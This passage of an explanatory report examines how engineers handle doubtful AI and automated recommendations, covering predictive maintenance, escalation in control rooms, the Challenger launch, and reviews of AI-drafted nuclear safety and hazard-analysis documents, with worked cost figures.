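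In the chassis division, the researchers used the company's documents and interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. From the interviews they identified 77 challenges in introducing predictive maintenance. The project was largely bottom-up, since the people who dealt with the warnings also discussed them in shop-floor meetings and proposed changes.

The other case was a factory with around 15,000 employees that mainly made small commercial vehicles. Sociologists carried out 28 interviews there, along with workplace observations, group discussions and workshops, but predictive maintenance was only one of their topics. This project was top-down. Management wanted to standardise the industrial robots' software and control all the robots from headquarters at once, which required a lot of coordination and led to many technical problems, some of them expensive.

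In both cases, an alert meant checking whether the machine needed work and whether the software did. An operator who finds the machine healthy may not have the knowledge or permission to deal with the software. At the chassis plant, experienced operators could propose and test a change, and someone more senior would approve or reject it. Sometimes the only way to test a warning is to ignore it and see whether the machine fails. Few employees would risk this unless the company had agreed beforehand to accept the cost of a failure.

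Herrmann draws recommendations from this work. Operators need time to examine a warning and need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge one. The service team must be able to understand why an operator overrode an alarm. Supervisors should look for repeated corrections, because these suggest that the software needs to change.

Herrmann also describes a German pump manufacturer that divides this work differently. Its service department monitors pumps at customers' sites, using fixed thresholds for known problems and machine learning to detect unusual behaviour the thresholds would miss. Data analysts assess the results together with electricians and mechatronic engineers, and they don't assume that every anomaly is a fault. The analysts also meet the software developers every week, so they can report false alarms directly to someone who can fix the cause,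 which the technicians in Zurich could not do.

The evidence for the wider argument is limited. The chassis plant's warnings initially came from rules that employees had written, and machine learning was the planned next step. The researchers also had no comparable plants without these practices, so they could describe the work predictive maintenance requires but could not measure how many breakdowns the extra coordination prevents. Several of the arrangements Herrmann discusses were untried options that interviewees were considering.

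### Why the systems take years to prove themselves

A railway with ten impending failures among 1,000 switches needs a long time to find out how well its model predicts failures. University of Nottingham researchers heard about this problem in several industries when they interviewed 13 specialists for a 2017 study. The specialists had experience in fields including trains, railway infrastructure, manufacturing, nuclear power and highways. Most had supplied, designed or introduced monitoring systems, so the interviews provide less information about the crews who receive the alerts.

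The specialists said that a trial could last several years, during which the organisation had to run the new system alongside the old maintenance routine. This gave staff more work at first, even if managers had bought the system to save labour. A department might also have to justify its spending every 12 months, while the system needed five years to show its value. Meanwhile, people who understood the sensors or the analysis changed jobs, and some organisations could no longer use the systems they had bought.

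Some interviewees distrusted "black box" products that hid their analysis. If two suppliers' systems gave different warnings, nobody could tell whether their thresholds were comparable. Simple red, amber and green displays also hid how uncertain a warning was. Planners might consult a system only once a week, so it had to be easy to pick up again. Where equipment deteriorated slowly and nothing seemed to happen for months, people could stop looking at the system.

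*Identifying Rail Asset Maintenance Processes*, another Nottingham study, describes maintenance decisions at two levels. Kefalidou, Golightly and Sharples interviewed railway maintenance experts as part of a project for an urban metro. Some decisions concern a single piece of equipment, such as whether to send an engineer to a failed switch, and others concern whole maintenance programmes. An alert that looks pointless to the crew may be useful at the programme level. If 20 switches of the same type all show rising current and none has failed, each visit may seem wasted, but together the alerts could show that the type needs a different lubricant. Someone can notice this pattern only if crews record what they found on each visit, including when they found nothing.

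### What newer software changes

Much of the recent work uses language models to help people search records from earlier alerts. Löwenmark and colleagues built MindRAG, a prototype that retrieves past sensor readings with the notes and work orders analysts attached to them. An analyst can ask which bearing faults have got worse since last week, or whether an alarm resembles an earlier one caused by a broken cable. Finding similar cases by hand can mean looking through hundreds of recordings.

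The prototype built by Löwenmark and colleagues could help with triage by comparing new faults with old ones. The British technicians made the same comparison but had to rely largely on memory. One experienced analyst helped to evaluate the prototype, and the early results were promising. Löwenmark and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype has no reliable model of how a fault will develop. Its maintenance advice is based on what people did in similar cases, so it can repeat their mistakes.

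*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) applies AI agents to the alerts and maintenance records of industrial chillers. A planner can ask which repairs to combine in the next maintenance window, and for two chillers the software found nine possible bundles of two to six jobs. Bundling reduces the cost of a false alarm because a crew already at the machine can check a doubtful alert in minutes. If this cut the cost of a visit from €500 to €100, an alert would need only a 0.5% chance of being real to justify a check.

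The same software predicts which type of work order will come next. The actual next order was missing from its list of predictions in 8.6% to 14.7% of cases. But a work order records a person's decision, not the condition of a machine. If a plant has always replaced a filter twice as often as necessary, a model can predict the next replacement perfectly even if the filter doesn't need replacing.

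For *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (around 2022), Zhu, Ebel and colleagues interviewed people who repair gas turbine parts. The engineers wanted software that made suggestions they could revise and left the decision to them. The resulting system recommends whether to use a part as it is, rework it or scrap it. Engineers can correct the recommendation, and the developers use the corrections to improve the model.

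A damaged part that goes back into service could destroy a turbine, so this system recommends the most serious option whose probability exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and the model gives a part a 40% chance of being usable, a 22% chance of needing rework and a 38% chance of being scrap. The system recommends scrapping it, even though "usable" is the most likely outcome. In tests on industry data, this rule reduced the share of predictions that were too optimistic from 8% to 5%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

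An engineer who sees only the word "scrap" may assume that the model is confident or, if the part looks fine, that the model is wrong. Zhu and colleagues advise showing how certain the model is. If the screen showed all three percentages and the 30% rule, the engineer could see that the recommendation is a precaution and that a closer inspection might save the part. A maintenance crew could likewise be told that a switch has a 15% chance of failing and why that is enough to send them out.

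## How doubtful recommendations are escalated

A maintenance engineer who doubts an alert can often send someone to look at the machine. In other work, the engineer may lack the information to settle a doubt or the authority to act on it, and then has to escalate the recommendation. Whether escalation helps depends on who is available, what information they can see and how long the operation can wait.

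### From the first doubt to the answer

Suppose the senior operator in the overload case opens GridOptions at 10 a.m. and finds a plan that looks good in every table, but solar output is well below the forecast the plan is based on. The operator suspects that the forecast used stale weather data, which nobody in the control room can correct.

The operator could call the forecasting team, a colleague who knows the region or the tool's developers. The forecasters can check whether the latest weather data arrived, and the colleague may know that a solar park is closed for repairs. The developers can explain how the tool would respond to a wrong forecast, but they may not be at work at night.

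A message that "the AI looks wrong" would give any of them little useful information. They need to know when the forecast came out, how far it differs from the measured output, which plan depends on it and the deadline. The operator has to order any redispatch by noon, so an answer at 12:30 would leave only the switching plans.

The power line may still overload while the operator waits, so it makes sense to prepare a fallback, for example by checking that the substation is clear of maintenance staff. A railway controller can stop the trains while waiting, and a planner can leave a machine switched off, but an air traffic controller cannot stop an aircraft in flight.

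The answer then has to reach both the operator and the software. If the forecasters give the operator a better figure by telephone but leave the old one in the system, the next shift will see the same misleading plan.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version of this process. Its framework for human oversight came out of a 2025 research seminar and uses air traffic control as an example, but it does not show what controllers actually do. The framework lists six responses to a recommendation, which the table applies to an invented conflict between two aircraft.

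| Response | If the software advises turning one aircraft left |
|---|---|
| Accept | Give the pilot the new heading |
| Override | Slow the other aircraft instead |
| Modify | Turn the aircraft left, but by a larger angle |
| Seek verification | Ask the pilot whether there is a storm on that side |
| Disable the function | Switch off the conflict advice for now and work manually |
| Escalate | Call technical support, or log the case for later analysis |

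"Escalate" is narrower here than in the overload case, because asking a supervisor counts as seeking verification. A controller with fifteen seconds to respond will rarely have time to escalate or seek verification. The controller can deal with the two aircraft by overriding the advice, and can report the problem afterwards.

Disabling a function also affects every later recommendation, so Gaube and colleagues reserve it for serious risks. They are less clear about who may do it. They say in one place that both controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system, and in another that supervisors decide whether systems are on or off. They also warn that oversight may fail if the division of responsibilities between these roles is unclear. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a control centre still has to decide which of its staff may switch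 a function off.

Reports then go to supervisors, who look for similar errors in several sectors, since one strange heading may be a fluke but three could point to a fault in the model. Safety engineers turn the controllers' complaints into technical specifications, and developers examine logs of accepted and rejected advice. According to Gaube and colleagues, most organisations test changes carefully, often in several weeks of simulation without an incident. The controller who reported the problem may therefore have to work around it for a long time.

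### When a second opinion is worth the delay

Suppose an AI system's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time, a colleague catches 60% of the errors, and acting on a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 100 units. Escalating a recommendation then prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6 units. This is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss of 4 units, but not if it causes a loss of 8.

The result changes quickly with the assumptions.

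| Situation | Chance the advice is wrong | Errors the colleague catches | Average saving | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 10% | 60% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Long delay | 10% | 60% | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Long delay, but the engineer has good reason for doubt | 30% | 60% | 18 | 8 | +10 |
| Short delay, but the colleague sees only the same screen | 10% | 20% | 2 | 4 | −2 |

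The third row may be more realistic than the first two because engineers do not escalate at random. Escalation becomes worthwhile when the chance of error reaches the loss from the delay divided by the loss from the errors a colleague would catch. This threshold is about 7% (4 ÷ 60) when the loss from the delay is 4 units, and about 13% (8 ÷ 60) when it is 8.

The calculation leaves out correct recommendations that a colleague rejects. If the colleague rejects 10% of them and each rejection loses 20 units, the average loss is 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8 units, which cancels nearly all of the gain in the first row. The calculation also assumes that the engineer would otherwise have accepted the advice. An engineer who would have found half of the errors alone gains less from asking.

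The harm a delay does depends on when it happens. A ten-minute delay may do almost no harm at 10 a.m., but at 11:55 it could rule out redispatch. This is a reason to raise a doubt early, even when it is still vague. But a supervisor who gets ten calls at once will answer all of them more slowly.

Averaging also makes one blackout equivalent to many small losses, which a grid company may not accept. The calculation covers only one decision. If a report leads the developers to fix a fault that would have spoiled fifty later recommendations, most of the benefit goes to people other than the engineer who reported it.

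### The Challenger launch

One of the most closely studied cases of engineers raising a doubt is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which did not involve AI. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened to their recommendation.

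Their doubt began with a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the seals and left black soot behind. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

Thiokol first spoke to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone at 5:45 p.m. One manager, Judson Lovingood, heard a recommendation to delay the launch and thought NASA's shuttle program manager in Houston should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed examining, and later confirmed that he had decided not to raise the matter with the program manager. If Thiokol had sent one written sentence asking for a delay, the two managers might at least have agreed on what it was recommending.

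In a second call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the seals, to quantify the concern. He couldn't, because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October. Another participant objected that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

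Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Lund testified that contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but that evening they had tried to prove that the booster would fail and were "unable to do that".

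The engineers were right to worry, but such proof was impossible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong expects it to be right and can't prove otherwise. In the example above, escalating it still saves ten units on average.

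In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA's managers and engineers together accepted O-ring damage for years. After each damaged flight they analysed the problem and judged the risk acceptable, and the next safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Vaughan had first assumed, like much of the public, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule, but the records pointed to a mistake instead of misconduct.

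NASA's formal reviews were supposed to catch such errors. At the lowest level, engineers could argue over thick packages of charts for a day. By the top review, the assessment had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their analysis. They could approve an assessment but had little independent evidence to challenge it.

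Vaughan also found that the commission had heard a selective account of the final evening. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. Boisjoly testified that nobody had spoken in favour of launching, but Vaughan reports that some of the other engineers did favour it. The managers may therefore have faced a more divided group than the hearings suggested. Boisjoly complained that Vaughan's explanation made the engineers "sound like puppets".

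NASA later let engineers take part in the whole review process and created a new safety office. But the office did not get the direct authority the commission had recommended, and safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003, foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that engineers asked for satellite images to assess the damage and managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A manager who demands evidence for a doubt may also control the means of getting it, so it helps if engineers can order a basic test or inspection themselves.

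### Limits set in advance and the authority to stop

A limit set in advance spares engineers from arguing about safety while everyone else waits. For example, a plant's rules may require a shutdown at a certain pressure, whatever the manager on duty thinks of the risk. But rules don't cover every situation. *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations* draws on Jan Hayes's interviews with the senior people on shift at a nuclear power station, a chemical plant and an air navigation service.

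A shift manager at a nuclear station came on duty after staff had found a failed weld inside a reactor that was shut down for maintenance. The station's other reactor was still running. The manager asked the technical specialists whether the running reactor could have the same fault and, if so, how bad the damage could credibly be. They couldn't rule out the fault or a significant gas leak, although they saw no danger of radiation escaping. The manager had no procedure for this situation and shut down the running reactor.

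The running reactor did have a similar fault, but later analysis showed that it couldn't have caused a leak. The shift manager had treated the specialists' uncertainty as a reason to stop, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove their concerns. The station lost a week's generation, but the site manager openly congratulated the shift manager on the decision. That matters because staff who expect punishment for a costly false alarm will be slower to raise the next one.

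Hayes chose to study organisations where things usually go right, and relied on managers' own accounts. The research therefore shows how experienced people can handle a doubt, but not how often they do or how many unnecessary shutdowns result.

In *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, Hayes (2012) describes how managers in the same three organisations drew a "line in the sand" once something abnormal had happened, deciding at what point they would stop. They took into account which safety barriers, such as backup equipment, were still working. Hayes suggests making this a formal procedure so that others could examine the decision.

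A grid company could combine both kinds of limit for an AI tool. A standing rule might require escalation if measured solar output differs from the forecast by more than 20%. At ten on a particular morning, before the pressure to wait has built up, the operator might also decide to order redispatch at noon unless the forecasters have explained the difference by then. These figures are invented, and a company would have to choose its own by checking how often each limit would have been triggered in the past.

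Some companies also give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they believe is unsafe without asking permission. The nuclear shift manager had a similar power over the reactor, while Thiokol's engineers could only advise. In the interviews Vaughan studied, one engineer regretted not doing more to stop the launch, but added, "really I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Formal authority might help such a person, although someone who feels too junior to object may also feel too junior to use it.

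The right to stop work doesn't help an engineer who thinks something needs to be started. *Toxic management erodes safety at world's safest nuclear plant* (The Japan Times, 2013) describes a dispute at the Byron nuclear station in Illinois, which had lost the use of its safety-related equipment. A reactor operator advised the shift manager to take steps that would start the emergency diesel generators, and repeated the advice after the shift manager rejected it. The account relies on unnamed sources, so the shift manager may have seen things differently. Still, the operator was unlikely to get a second opinion by going back to the same person, and would have needed someone else to call or permission to start the generators without the shift manager's approval.

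An engineer could face the same difficulty when an AI tool raises no alarm. If the software shows a healthy grid but the engineer suspects an overload, there is no recommendation to reject and no job to stop. The engineer needs a way to ask for a check or a precaution.

### Network Rail and the damaged bridge

After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a fake picture of severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of it at 00:30 and immediately suspended services over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. The line was closed for about an hour and a half and 32 trains were late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged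 UK bridge* (2025).

The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later explained in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its teams follow set procedures to caution or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while others check the report against drivers' accounts, CCTV and structural monitoring. Network Rail can therefore protect trains before deciding whether a picture is genuine.

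Closing the line after a doubtful report of bridge damage makes sense because stopping trains is fairly safe and a collapsed bridge could kill many people. If a closure does 4 units of harm and a train on a broken bridge would do 100,000, closing the line is worthwhile when the chance of real damage is above 1 in 25,000, assuming an inspection would find it. But anyone with an image generator can now fake such a report, and frequent hoaxes would make the policy disruptive. A camera that shows the bridge clearly at night could reduce the disruption from each hoax without making staff more reluctant to stop trains.

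The case is only loosely related to escalating an AI recommendation, because the picture came from outside the railway and no tool had advised anyone to close the line. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that AI was suspected but nobody had verified the picture's source. Hendy's answer describes the general procedure, but not who made the decision that night or whether anyone suspected a fake before the engineers arrived.

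### Doubts about a model's output

Little direct evidence shows how engineers in power grids, railways, aviation or nuclear plants escalate doubtful AI recommendations. A related example is the German pump manufacturer, whose analysts meet the software developers every week. These meetings can improve the software without helping anyone decide an urgent case. Most conclusions about urgent cases are inferences from older studies of engineers who doubted equipment or each other's analysis.

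Some of the findings should carry over to AI because they concern organisations more than technology. A summary of a model's errors can lose its warnings on the way to senior managers as easily as a summary of O-ring damage can. If a forecast is often wrong but nothing bad happens, staff may start to see the errors as normal. A reviewer who receives only the model's own charts will depend on them as heavily as NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project groups.

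An engineer who doubts a neural network may have less evidence than Boisjoly, who had photographs of soot and a physical explanation for how cold would affect rubber. The engineer may know only that the network's answer looks odd, and the developers may not be able to explain it either. A demand for proof would then be even harder to meet than it was for Thiokol.

Software is often easier to test than a booster rocket. A grid operator can run a simulation with a corrected forecast in minutes, whereas Thiokol's engineers waited months for data on their seals. This is a good reason to keep the exact inputs and software version with every escalated recommendation, because nobody can repeat the calculation without them.

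A control room also has more decisions to make. The Challenger teleconference had 34 participants and concerned a single launch. No control room could convene that many people for dozens of recommendations per shift, so an AI tool needs a quick route for escalating ordinary doubts and a slower one for the few recommendations that could cause a disaster.

It is unclear whether people find it easier to question software than a colleague. They can't offend the software, but they might offend a manager who has promised high usage. The shift manager's two questions about the weld would be useful in either case: could the same fault be present elsewhere, and what is the worst it could credibly do? If twenty control rooms use the same model, an error that one operator finds may also appear in the other nineteen.

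## Signing work that an AI helped to draft

Engineers can pass a recommendation they doubt to someone else, but they are personally responsible for any document they sign. Many designs and technical reports need a licensed engineer's signature, often with an official stamp called a seal. AI software can now draft some of these documents in a day. The engineer then has to decide how much checking the signature requires, and whether checking a finished draft is enough.

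### What the signature asserts

An engineer's signature on a document asserts that the engineer was competent to do the work and was in responsible charge of it, but doesn't guarantee that the document is free of mistakes. In North Carolina, according to the training slides *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), responsible charge means having direct control and full professional knowledge of the work. The engineer must also have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

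*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), uses an even more demanding definition of responsible charge. The engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not meet this definition. An engineer who only reads an AI's completed design may therefore not be in responsible charge, even if every number is right.

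In the case, an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had lost the mentor who reviewed A's drafts to retirement. A used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. A checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

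NSPE's ethics board decided that using AI for the plans was acceptable in itself, but Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to stay in responsible charge of them. The board found Engineer A's work on the report only partly ethical. Engineer A had checked the report properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.

The board's approval of the checking is hard to reconcile with its own definition, since A also reviewed the report after the AI had written it. The board compares this review to checking an intern's draft, but it also expects an engineer to give an intern or an AI guidelines and constraints, and to challenge the result. A had at least observed the site for over a year and gathered the information for the report. For a bridge calculation, similar involvement might mean choosing the loads, the design code and the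 acceptable limits before the AI starts, then checking the intermediate results.

### How structural engineers treated earlier software

Engineers had to decide how far to trust computers long before AI could draft a report. Laurie and Becker warned in *Responsible Use of Computer Technology by Engineers* that engineers were prime targets for claims when computer-related failures caused losses in construction. Liability also seems to have affected how much engineers automated.

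Diane Bailey and Paul Leonardi spent a decade observing and interviewing engineers for *Technology Choices*. In *The Future of Work*, Bailey compares two of the occupations they studied. Structural engineers were legally liable for their buildings and resisted automating their design and analysis software. They wanted to return to the model of the building at each step and rethink their assumptions. Hardware engineers, who were not legally liable for their computer chips, wanted to automate the whole process and saw only the final model in each test.

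*Minding the Gaps*, a paper from the same research, examines the points where one program's output has to become another program's input. Hardware engineers automated these transfers. Structural engineers used computers for the analysis but continued to make the transfers by hand. This took a lot of time, but each transfer gave them a reason to look at the numbers.

Bailey presents legal codes and licensing as one factor among several, and the two occupations differ in other ways. A chip company can test prototypes before it sells anything, whereas a structural engineer's design is usually built only once. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the structural engineers' caution came from liability. But an AI tool that goes straight from design data to a finished report removes the pauses that structural engineers deliberately kept, so an engineer who wants them has to add them back.

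### What reviewers found in a nuclear draft

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, is one of the most detailed accounts of experts reviewing an AI-drafted safety document. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility, which can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the draft.

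The reviewers found that the draft gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts, a figure one of them thought the software had taken from larger reactors of the same general type. The draft also included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this design did not use. It gave few design values, partly because the source documents lacked some of them and the software couldn't read tables or images. It also contained fragments of conversation between the AI agents.

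A wrong leak-rate limit is much more dangerous than those fragments, which are embarrassing but easy to spot. The design document set the containment building's maximum leak rate in a pressure test at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool gave 10,500. If a test team used that figure, a building that leaked 8,000 would pass.

The tool's settings also affected what it left out and what it added. When it divided the source documents into passages with no overlap, the draft covered the reactor building but didn't reliably cover the cooling systems. When it accepted loosely relevant passages, it added features such as secondary control centres, which are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in the source documents. Someone who reads only the finished chapter can't see that with another setting the tool would have left out something else.

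The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these results are already out of date. Sinha Roy and colleagues also had two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write one section, and both gave the correct leak rate. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Claude received full marks in every category, including for a passage about that system. But the passage describes a shutdown when two out of four channels agree, and then lists only three channels. The design documents may explain this, but an engineer should account for the fourth channel before signing.

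The analysts called the chapter incomplete. They estimated that starting from it would save about 50% of the usual time, but nobody timed the work. The study also had no human-written chapter in the same new format for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the AI made more mistakes than a person would have.

The US Department of Energy reports a larger time saving from another tool. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool drafted a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. An expert said the draft was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. If an engineer spent ten minutes checking each page, the review would take about 35 hours. That would still save a lot of time, but tracing every value to its source could take much longer.

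The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses AI too, and an official there credits it with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If the applicant and the regulator rely on similar models, both might overlook the same omission. The AI Now Institute, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely. The Idaho results support that concern for unchecked drafts, but they don't show how many errors remain in finished applications after review.

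### What to check before signing

The most important checks depend on the kind of document, because a plausible mistake looks different in each.

| Document | A mistake that can look right | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Correct arithmetic with the wrong load, unit or edition of the design code | Trace the inputs to their sources and repeat the critical case by another method |
| Inspection report | A clean result for a part nobody inspected | Compare each finding with the photographs, measurements and inspector's notes |
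| Hazard analysis | A full table with one hazard missing | List the hazards before reading the draft, then compare |
| Licensing document | A value or system from another design | Trace each value to the current design and check that it is the same throughout |

The engineer also has to know how the software produced the draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to an AI hazard-analysis tool and identifies several ways the process around the model could fail. For example, the tool might fail to log a request to the model, or it might email a report with unresolved validation errors. The document could look clean in either case, so the engineer also needs the log and the validation results before signing.

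### Tests of language models in hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is harder to check than a leak rate because no source document contains the complete answer. Chemical plants commonly use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Imperial Chemical Industries developed in the 1960s. A team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, pressure, level and other conditions in each section. For "more level" in a tank, the team asks what could overfill it, what would happen then and what would prevent it. In 2005, an overfilled tower at BP's Texas City refinery led to an explosion that killed 15 workers.

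Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models also tended to recommend procedural safeguards. For an overfilled tank, that might mean telling an operator to watch the level instead of installing a valve that closes automatically.

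These percentages measure how much of the AI's output was valid, not how many of the expert's hazards it missed. An engineer can remove an invalid scenario from the worksheet, but has to think of a missing one without help.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding control actions that would be unsafe in certain circumstances. For example, an automatic emergency brake could fail to brake for an obstacle, brake when the road is clear, brake too late or release too soon. Each of these can cause an accident even if no component has broken.

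In an early test with ChatGPT, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to emergency braking and electricity demand management. They found the results unreliable without human intervention, but thought a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each worked alone. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports another study, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. All these results come from older models.

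Engineers can reduce omissions by asking the model repeatedly. But in the automated STPA method of *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a larger share of the output was wrong as the number of extraction queries grew. The method uses further queries to filter out the false results. Without such a filter, an engineer who asks for more hazards may get a longer list that takes more time to check.

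The newest large test covers cars instead of chemical plants and uses neither HAZOP nor STPA. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. For each traffic situation, certified engineers had described the hazard and the people at risk, and had rated how often the situation occurs, how severe the injuries could be and how easily people could avoid harm. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

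Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the cases. The models were very good at naming who was at risk but much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the given situation. The best score on that task was only 0.2 out of 1. In one example, the model left out that the road ran downhill and that the car ahead was 33 metres away. Criticizing the model for omitting the slope may be slightly unfair, because the scenario summary gives the distance but describes the road only as an "urban road".

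The ratings were also poor. The best model, GPT-5.5, chose the right safety level in 41.5% of cases and scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues ran each model with two kinds of prompt, making 18 combinations. They also wrote a few simple rules based on details such as speed and the type of road user. The rules beat 13 of the combinations at rating how avoidable the harm was, and five at rating the overall safety level.

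Some errors were overcautious. In a case with a pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead, experts chose level B because the driver had time to react, but the model assigned the stricter D, which would impose unnecessary and probably expensive requirements. Underrating a hazard is more dangerous. With ordinary prompts, models assigned QM, which means no safety level, to 14.9% of the cases that needed one. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, this rose to 41%, so a draft with a longer explanation may deserve more suspicion.

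The benchmark covers a single malfunction, and newer models may do better. Its results also don't automatically apply to chemical plants or railways. Still, they suggest that engineers should make the risk ratings themselves, even if a model has described the hazards plausibly. There is also little evidence from everyday use. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review, found that most systems were still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

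### How a draft can narrow the search

A draft that leaves out a hazard can also discourage the engineer from looking for it. Siddique calls this the competence shadow: the AI's limited knowledge narrows the range of hazards that the engineer considers. For example, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions for a robot that cares for elderly people, but miss that a person with dementia may not understand the robot's warnings. An engineer who starts from that list may spend the review checking collision scenarios rather than looking for missing hazards.

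Siddique identifies four reasons engineers may miss hazards that an AI draft omits. The draft frames the problem, so hazards outside its categories are harder to think of. Checking what is on the page takes time away from looking for what is missing. Engineers may also doubt a hazard they have found if the AI didn't mention it. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the review. The first three resemble automation bias, while the fourth comes from the organisation.

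The paper then compares four ways of working. In its main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial review | The AI drafts the analysis and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
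| Tool support | Engineers do the analysis, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human first | An engineer finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Suppose there are 100 issues. In serial review, the AI finds 65 and the engineer has a chance to find the other 35. Siddique assumes that four factors reduce the engineer's normal ability to find them. Framing leaves 80% of that ability, attention leaves 30% of what remains, self-doubt leaves 70% of that, and lost time leaves 60% of that. Together they leave about 10%, so the engineer's chance of finding each issue the AI missed falls from 85% to less than 9%, and the review adds only three issues.

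Serial review finds *a* + (1 − *a*)*sh*, where *h* is the share the engineer finds alone, *a* is the share the AI finds and *s* is the share of the engineer's ability that remains. It matches the engineer working alone only if *a* is at least *h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *sh*). Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but the formula gives about 84% with the paper's own numbers, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

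In the human-first arrangement, the engineer finds 85 issues before seeing any AI output. The AI could find 65% of the other 15, but Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's analysis reduces the number it finds by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its suggestions. The AI therefore adds almost five issues.

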